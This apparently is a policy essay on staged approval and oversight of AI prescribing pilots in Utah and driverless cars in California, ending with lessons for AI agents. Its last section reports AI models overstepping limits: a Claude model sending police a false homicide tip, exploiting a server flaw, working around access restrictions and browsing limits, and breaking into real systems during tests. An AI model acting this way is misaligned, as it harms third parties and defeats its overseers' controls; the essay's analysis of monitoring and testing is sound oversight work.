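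The state had the better argument about immediate danger, since stopping a phase in which doctors had to approve every prescription would have protected few patients. The board had a stronger case on consultation, because the ten weeks between signing and launch were long enough for the state to show the drug list to the board's doctors and physician assistants, whose job is to protect the public.

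Two weeks later, the AI office proposed changes that met some of the board's objections. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, it responded to criticism of particular drugs by members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed to:

- remove flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs
- ask patients about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and send any yes to a doctor
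- stop the system from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids
- require a recent blood test and a doctor's visit at about 90 days for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone

The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a sentence in its terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

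Specialists had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. A second group of clinicians found problems that the first had missed, which supports the board's argument for being consulted earlier.

### Whether ordinary renewals are any safer

The state argues more broadly that the board compared Doctronic with an ideal rather than with current practice. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests.

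These comparisons are fair but incomplete. The office conceded that there is limited national data on how carefully clinics review renewals. It also conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

The memorandum considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record, but recommended that the company only encourage this, or offer a free telehealth visit, and note the reasons patients give for declining. A requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

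The office also reasoned that medical records would add little safety, because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. That is unconvincing, because the list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and elsewhere in the memorandum the office names kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests as useful information in a record.

Easier renewals could prevent harm, since patients who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, estimates that about 30% of the total is due to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost. Three months into the pilot, the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such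 as service in several languages and at any hour.

### The first five months of results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| System's recommendation | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
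| Renew | 720 (72%) | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
| Send to a doctor | 280 (28%) | 193 (69%) | 87 thought it overcautious |

The 1,000 is only a convenient base. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the real sample small but does not give its size. Under the contract, phase one was due to end after 250 patients, so the total may have been in the hundreds. It could be higher, because patients can make several requests and moving to phase two also needs the office's approval.

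The table also shows that the system missed about a quarter of the cases that concerned the first reviewer, a less favorable result than the 91% figure. The reviewer thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more information or a doctor's attention. The system escalated 193 of these and recommended renewing the other 65.

A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. For 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify renewal. That leaves about 22 doubtful renewals per 1,000 requests instead of 65. But this method can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor did not re-examine the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer check would also send a random sample of those to a second reviewer, who would probably question some of them.

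Utah officials later told the board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing the AI with people doing the same task is sensible, and the result is encouraging. It shows that the system's recommendations resemble a doctor's, but not how often the doctors are right.

### Why concordance is not accuracy

Concordance measures whether two decisions match. Accuracy measures whether a decision was correct, and for that somebody needs to know the right answer independently.

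The reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a woman who takes metformin has developed kidney disease, but she doesn't mention it and her pharmacy record doesn't show it. The system recommends renewal, and the doctor, reading the same answers, agrees. The case counts as a success in the pilot, although a blood test would have led both to a different decision.

Doctors may also defer to a recommendation that is already on the screen, a tendency called automation bias. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages, and most of the primary care doctors they tested missed them. In Utah, the reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result.

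High agreement is easy to reach when most requests are routine. If 98 in 100 renewals were safe, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous requests. The reviewers' answers suggest that Doctronic's system does much better than such a program, since it escalated three-quarters of the cases that worried them. But the danger lies in the few it missed, which barely affect an average over all requests.

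The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June that concordance rates alone do not establish safety for independent use. It urged the board to oppose renewals without a doctor's prior approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients. It wants studies to measure missed problems and wrongly denied refills as well as concordance.

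Utah could get much of this evidence while doctors still check everything. Testers could mix invented patients with known hazards, such as a new pregnancy or a drug interaction, into the queue and count how many of the hazards the system and the reviewers each catch. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the AI's. For a sample of real patients, a doctor outside the company could compare the decision with the full medical record, and the pilot could include a check on those patients 90 days later. Running the same test on renewals from ordinary clinics would also help settle the argument over whether those renewals are safer.

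### How rare an error the results could rule out

Even with perfect reviewers, a small sample can't show that serious errors are rare. If the reviewers checked n renewals that the system recommended and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

| Requests reviewed | Renewals recommended (72%) | Highest plausible rate of serious error | Serious errors possible in 100,000 renewals |
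|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 1.7%, or 1 in 60 | About 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 0.4%, or 1 in 240 | About 420 |
| 5,000 | 3,600 | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200 | About 80 |

These limits double if reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, and they leave out harms that take months to appear.

A regulator could use the same calculation in reverse. It would first choose an acceptable rate of serious error, preferably based on the rate in ordinary practice, and then set the length of the fully reviewed phase to match. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 recommended renewals without a serious error, or roughly 4,200 requests at the rate Doctronic recommends renewal.

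Utah has since lengthened the first phase. The original plan let the pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. The office must still approve the move. The original list sorted the drugs into nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, doctors will have reviewed 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group moves on.

This is an improvement because good results with antihistamines no longer help blood thinners advance. However, 250 renewals without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, which seems high for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. A risky drug can also go largely untested in a large group of safer ones. Most heart patients take common drugs such as lisinopril, so 250 cardiovascular renewals could include very few of the most hazardous medicines.

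### Changes after approval

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned of "scope creep". As TechTarget summarises her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, once an institution accepts an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

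Two of Doctronic's plans fit her description. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had judged 31% of its escalations overcautious. Pavelle hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss injections once the system has proved safe.

Both changes could help patients, but the existing results would not apply to the altered system. A less cautious version would approve some of the 87 requests per 1,000 that doctors thought it had escalated needlessly, and probably some of the 193 that it had rightly escalated. In its data sheet, the AI office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and said it was not in a hurry to reduce it. A stricter safeguard would require full review of a fixed number of cases for any retuned version and for each new class of drugs.

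### Proposals to license AI

In *Health Affairs*, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a licensing system for AI. He argues that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that AI tools working like clinicians need a common standard of readiness too. Utah officials are considering something similar as one of their long-term models. Under that model, an AI would go through training that the FDA evaluates, then a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and would afterwards remain subject to the licensing division's enforcement.

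A licence would give regulators something to suspend, which the medical board lacked in April. It would also let one state rely on another's assessment. Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona, and similar trial programmes exist in Texas and Wyoming.

The analogy with doctors has several limits, though. A company can replace its model overnight, so the model in use may not be the one that passed the examination. A flaw in a program repeats in every similar case, so it can affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit. Software also lacks the fear of losing a licence, which may make doctors more careful. In July, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and ten other organisations asked the Federation to oppose AI renewal systems for now, arguing that software cannot take on a doctor's professional duties and that companies avoid the liability that doctors face (Public Citizen,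 2026).

If states license AI, the licence should cover a specific version and set of tasks, expire when either changes, and hold the company responsible for errors. Utah's agreements already do part of this: each covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. Public Citizen's group asked boards to require records of what the AI recommended and when a clinician overruled it. Any licensing body would need these records to investigate a complaint.

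### Approvals in October 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, from its list. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office says it must decide whether to extend it. On October 9, Bruce (2026) still counted Doctronic among the state's pilots and reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the experiment.

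The other pilots are narrower. Legion Health's AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances, such as common antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI will handle routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the latter two had not started by October 8.

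Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne submit photos of their face and answer questions, and the AI chooses from a fixed set of creams and gels. The pilot excludes pregnant and breastfeeding patients, and the AI cannot prescribe pills. Doctors approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review each one afterwards for the next 500, and check samples after that.

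Starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than continuing one, but a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong dose of a blood thinner. The state has also set clearer conditions for Nolla than it first set for Doctronic. To leave the first stage, the system's decisions must match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand the case to a person. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and doctors resume full review of every prescription.

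The requirement on hard stops is probably the more useful of the two. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the 95% threshold may not test it much. The result also depends on how the state counts agreement. Under Nolla's threshold, Doctronic would fail with the 91% agreement from its first reviewer but pass with the 97% it reached after a second opinion.

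Federal law could still interfere with all of these pilots, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that Doctronic's AI meets the legal definition of a device. He wants the state to suspend that pilot and redesign it, partly because he expects its methods to produce poor data. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, so oversight falls mainly to Utah.

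Those checks now include people from outside the companies. The medical board has a working group that meets the AI office regularly, and the state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators in October along with the new pilots. These evaluators will vet new proposals, while auditing firms and academic groups examine decision logs with patients' names removed and try to break the safeguards. The logs can reveal a missed hard stop, but to find errors involving an illness the patient never mentioned, the evaluators would need to choose their own sample of patients and, with consent, see their full medical records.

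## Suspending and restoring permits for driverless cars

California approved driverless cars in stages years before Utah tried staged approval for AI prescribing. In October 2023 the state stopped Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, partway through this process by suspending its permits, and Cruise never ran a driverless service again. Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has kept its permits through several recalls and federal investigations.

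### Permits and reports in California

A company needs approval from two California agencies before it can charge for driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls.

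The California DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for commercial service, called deployment. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies with ordinary-sized cars must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. A deployment permit covers only certain areas, road types, speeds and conditions. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must apply again and test for another 25,000 miles to add an area or a new vehicle.

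The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan, which covers issues like helping riders find the right car and dealing with hostile people outside it. Commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless commercial service, and staff can approve later changes.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how the CPUC and the DMV divide the work. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars might block buses and trolleys, and pointed to a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. They then approved the expansion in August 2026, replying to the objection that road safety was the DMV's responsibility.

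Companies must send the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA, and a copy of any defect report on the same day. Every quarter they report the miles driven and each time a car got stuck. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. The DMV can therefore learn about dangerous driving that did not end in a crash.

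These duties apply only to companies with driverless-car permits. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla runs its Bay Area "Robotaxi" service with a person in the driver's seat, under the same kind of permit that limousine companies use, which does not require these reports.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

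Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the dragging to software that classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

The car could have gone further, because its software allowed it to move as much as 100 feet, according to the blogger Luu, who wrote detailed notes on the outside review. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a broken sensor.

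### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next morning. The DMV says the video Cruise presented ended at the car's first stop and that nobody mentioned any further movement. Officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that more than 100 people at Cruise, including some who briefed officials, had known about the dragging before the meetings. Cruise staff had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

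According to Luu's notes, an engineer raised the car's second movement in an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. About three hours later, the chief executive and the head of communications decided not to correct a press statement that omitted it. When safety and engineering staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The second did too, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it.

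Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise had commissioned the review, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators, so they could not settle what the DMV saw. Cruise could have avoided the dispute by mentioning the dragging in the meeting.

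In November 2024, about ten months after the review came out, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission concerned a written report, so it does not directly contradict the lawyers' findings about the meetings, but it is a good reason for regulators not to rely only on a review the company paid for.

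### Suspension, penalties and closure

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. There is "no set time for a suspension", according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). CBS News reported that Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but the company soon stopped all its driving nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to update their software, and its chief executive left.

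The CPUC sought to penalize Cruise for withholding information for 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked why the company should not pay the maximum fine of $7,500 a day. Cruise then raised its offer to the full $112,500, which the commissioners approved in June 2024. They rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

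| Consequence | For the crash | For the incomplete account |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Recall of 950 cars, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| $8 million settlement with the injured woman | Yes | No |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | No | Yes |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | No | Yes |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | No | Yes |

The crash and the incomplete account of it did different kinds of harm. The woman suffered serious injuries, first from the Nissan and then from Cruise's car. The software fault caused Cruise's car to drag her, which the DMV said may have made her injuries worse.

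Because Cruise's account was incomplete, the DMV could not properly assess the car, and other people remained exposed to it. The DMV received the full video ten days after the meeting and took another 11 days to suspend the permits, so the incomplete account explains only part of the delay. A software update could fix the pullover fault, but it could not show that Cruise would report the next crash honestly. Cruise's account became a separate offence, as did the statements of lawyers who misled judges about false citations.

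The federal penalties included supervision. NHTSA put Cruise under a two-year order, extendable by a year, that required quarterly meetings and reports on its miles driven, software updates and traffic violations. The criminal case ended in a three-year agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024), and Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme.

Cruise began returning to the roads in spring 2024 with people at the wheel, first in Phoenix and then in Texas. That autumn it sent a few cars with human drivers back to the Bay Area. It had not restarted driverless rides when General Motors announced, on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably contributed, but if GM had deeper doubts about the business, it might have closed it anyway. The closure came weeks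 after the criminal settlement, so nobody found out whether the federal supervision would have worked on a driverless service.

### Waymo's recalls and the school buses

Electrek reported in August 2026 that Waymo had about 3,000 cars and had completed more than 20 million trips. Its service covered 1,400 square miles in 11 cities. The company had recalled its software at least four times by the end of 2025:

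- February 2024, 444 cars: two of them had hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it
- June 2024, 672 cars: one had hit a utility pole
- May 2025, 1,212 cars: some had run into gates, chains and similar barriers
- December 2025, about 3,000 cars: some had illegally passed stopped school buses

A software recall does not necessarily take cars off the road for long. The company reports the defect to NHTSA and fixes it with an update, and may finish installing the update before the recall becomes public.

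The school bus recall shows why a software update is not enough. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin, Texas, school district then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry.

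That month a Waymo car also hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That estimate does not show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly near a school.

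The DMV treated Waymo differently from Cruise, approving a large expansion on November 21, 2025, while NHTSA's school bus investigation was open. Several facts help explain why. Regulators had not accused Waymo of hiding these faults, and the reported school bus violations had not injured a child and happened outside California.

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it, by reducing a company's fleet, area or hours or by requiring a safety driver. A regulator with these powers could have restricted Waymo's hours, as the Austin district wanted, until the company showed that its cars stopped for buses.

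### Waymo compared with human drivers

The human comparator is the error rate of people doing the same task, which for driving means crashes per mile on similar roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's researchers, compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates from the same areas.

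Waymo had an estimated 85% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The range is wide because these crashes are rare. It also had an estimated 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In February 2026 Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

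Insurance claims provide a second measure. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. Human-driven cars from recent model years also did much worse than Waymo's. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they measure something slightly different from crash counts.

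Waymo employees worked on both studies, which is a reason for caution. Outsiders can check part of the work because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to check because many people never report minor crashes to the police. Researchers have to estimate the number of unreported crashes, and a high estimate makes Waymo look better. This matters less for crashes with serious injuries, which people usually report.

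The average human driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city might reasonably want a robotaxi to drive as safely as a sober professional. Most of Waymo's early miles were on city streets, so its record is weaker evidence of safety on freeways, where it opened rides to the public only in November 2025. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

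Even with these problems, there is strong evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries than human drivers. The reported gap is too large for a moderate error in the human rate to eliminate.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the distance is about 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or 275 million miles.

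100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring more common outcomes takes far fewer miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Waymo long ago drove enough miles for its injury and crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. It has had both injuries and crashes, so the comparison now rests on those rates rather than on a clean record. By 56.7 million miles, there was also enough data to compare serious-injury crashes, since the whole confidence interval was in Waymo's favour.

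Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with statistical confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles through September 2025, less than half of that distance, and at least two people had already died by then in crashes that involved a Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit him. Waymo's cars have since driven much further and may have passed 275 million miles, but that figure doesn't apply to a record that includes deaths.

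Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash, but a fair comparison must still count both, because the human rate also includes deaths that a particular driver could not have prevented. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. That is probably too harsh on Waymo, since the human rate counts each death once even when several vehicles are involved. A better comparison would use the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher.

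Showing that driverless cars are clearly better takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take about 11 billion miles to show reliably that their fatality rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. If Waymo's 3,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need about a century to cover that distance. A much larger improvement could be detected sooner, but for now serious injuries are the best available substitute for deaths as a measure of safety.

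### Conditions for restoring a permit

A company's overall crash rate does not show whether it has fixed a particular fault. According to Luu's notes, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before its first pedestrian injury. If such an event happens once in 5 million miles, a 50,000-mile test has about a 1% chance of including one. Rare faults therefore need deliberate tests, although the mileage requirement can expose common ones.

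The DMV's rules do not specify those tests. A suspended company must explain how it has dealt with the problem, and the department lifts the suspension once satisfied. The rules set no minimum mileage for a return and do not require an outside audit.

The CPUC may also simplify its own process. A DMV suspension automatically suspends a company's CPUC permit, but the existing rules are unclear about how to restore it. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated September 4 that takes effect only if commissioners approve it, would require the company to show that it had regained its DMV permit and solved the problem. Staff could then restore the CPUC permit or refer difficult cases to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency and airport had wanted staff to restore permits only for pilot services with a safety driver, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading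 anyone. The proposal is reasonable for routine cases, but commissioners should decide a case like Cruise's in public, because it depends on whether to believe the company again.

For a serious suspension, a regulator could set four conditions before it sees any results.

The company should report more than it did before. NHTSA's order for Cruise is a useful model because it covered miles, software changes and traffic violations as well as crashes. Regulators should also get the original recordings from before and after a collision. California's new rules require cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a crash, but as worded they do not require data from after the crash, which is when Cruise's car dragged the woman.

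The company should show that its software fix corrects the original fault. For Cruise, this would have meant recreating the collision in simulation and on a closed track, with people and objects in different positions under the car, and showing that the car stayed still. For Waymo, it would mean testing its cars many times around stopped school buses, then counting violations on real roads after the update.

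Driving should resume in stages, starting with safety drivers, a small fleet and limited hours. The mileage required at each stage should be based on an outcome common enough to measure. To show that serious traffic violations happen less than once in 100,000 miles, a company would need about 300,000 miles without one. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in two months. Any violation during that time should prompt an investigation and restart the count, and a misleading report should end the trial.

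The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays. Quinn Emanuel's review did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars, and Exponent studied only the collision. An auditor appointed by the DMV could have examined the engineering and how staff reported bad news, and interviewed the officials who attended the meetings. It could also have compared a sample of Cruise's other crash reports with the recordings. NHTSA says Cruise later amended four of those reports to add missing details.

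## Applying these standards to more capable AI systems

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, are harder to test and control than robotaxis. When California suspends a robotaxi permit, it is clear which cars must leave the road, and the company can test a fix by driving them again. An agent's maker may replace the underlying model within weeks, and the people affected by an error may never notice it. In Philadelphia in 2026, the police did not know that an AI model had sent them a false tip until the model's maker told them.

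### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

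Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give personal details or send anything destructive, but it had not forbidden sending forms in general. Part of the fault therefore lay in how the company deployed the model for the test.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28 (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). It told the police nine days after that, on October 7 (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It said its own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was still serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide.

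The 72 days were a failure of monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. The nine days are harder to excuse, because the company could have sent the police a short warning before it finished investigating. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Lnu* expected lawyers to report an error immediately.

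To its credit, Anthropic reported the tip before any outsider had noticed, whereas Cruise's regulator learned about the dragging from another agency. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) also disclosed that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

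Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can't easily check this, because the report does not name the organisations, partly at their request. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police department issued a statement.

The company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. It is changing its training, and it has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A published miss rate would let outsiders judge whether it has met that condition. For example, if testers planted 300 such incidents and the monitors caught every one, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below about 1% for incidents of that kind.

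### Five kinds of evidence applied to agents

Gatekeepers have mostly relied on five kinds of evidence about AI. All five can still be useful for agents, but under narrower conditions.

| Evidence | Does it work for an agent? | What an institution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed human checking | Only if the person checks before the agent acts and can judge the work | Approval before steps that are hard to undo, and tests of the reviewers |
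| Error rate | Yes, for common errors in the version tested | A new test when the model, its tools or its tasks change |
| Concordance rate | Poorly, because a reviewer who cannot see an error will agree with it | Reviewers who decide first, and a later check against what happened |
| Clean record | Only if someone searched for failures | Full logs and a measured rate at which the search finds planted failures |
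| Outside certification | Yes, for a stated version and set of tasks | Assessors with access before release, and an expiry date |

### Test results expire when the model changes

A test measures one version of a model, and the next version can be better or worse. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, attacked real computers during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic then simulated the exercise and reported in a September 9 post that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A regulator who applied the Mythos 5 figure to the newer models would have overstated their danger. With citations, the newer GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-4o.

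A model can do very different kinds of harm when it has a web browser than when it only answers questions, so an approval should also list the tools and accounts the system may use.

OpenAI has promised to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It has also promised to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. The second promise is more useful, because a model that changes every month could go through six versions between scheduled reviews. But it depends on the company recognising that a change matters.

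Repeating a full test for every version takes a lot of specialist time. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 tasks, an institution needs about 3,000 error-free trials. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check each one, the test takes 500 hours. With a new version every month, that is full-time work for about three people.

A quicker method is to run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 tasks and have specialists check only the tasks where the results differ. If 5% differ, the specialists have 150 tasks to check, which takes 25 hours. This would show whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it would not detect mistakes that both versions make. An institution could use the quicker test for each update and repeat the full one once a year, or when the vendor makes a large change. The vendor should not see the tasks, since it could train the model on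 them. A developer could commit to such tests in advance, as medical device makers do in the change plans that the FDA approves.

### Rare failures need more trials than anyone runs

Kalra and Paddock's argument about deaths and driverless miles also applies to agents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, covering six test runs (about one in 23,500), in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

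An outside certifier who ran 1,000 such tests would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of these break-ins. The certifier would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show that the true rate was below one in 23,500. The runs in which Claude broke in each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A developer can run thousands of tests at once, which is an advantage over test-driving cars, but someone would still have to examine 70,000 long transcripts.

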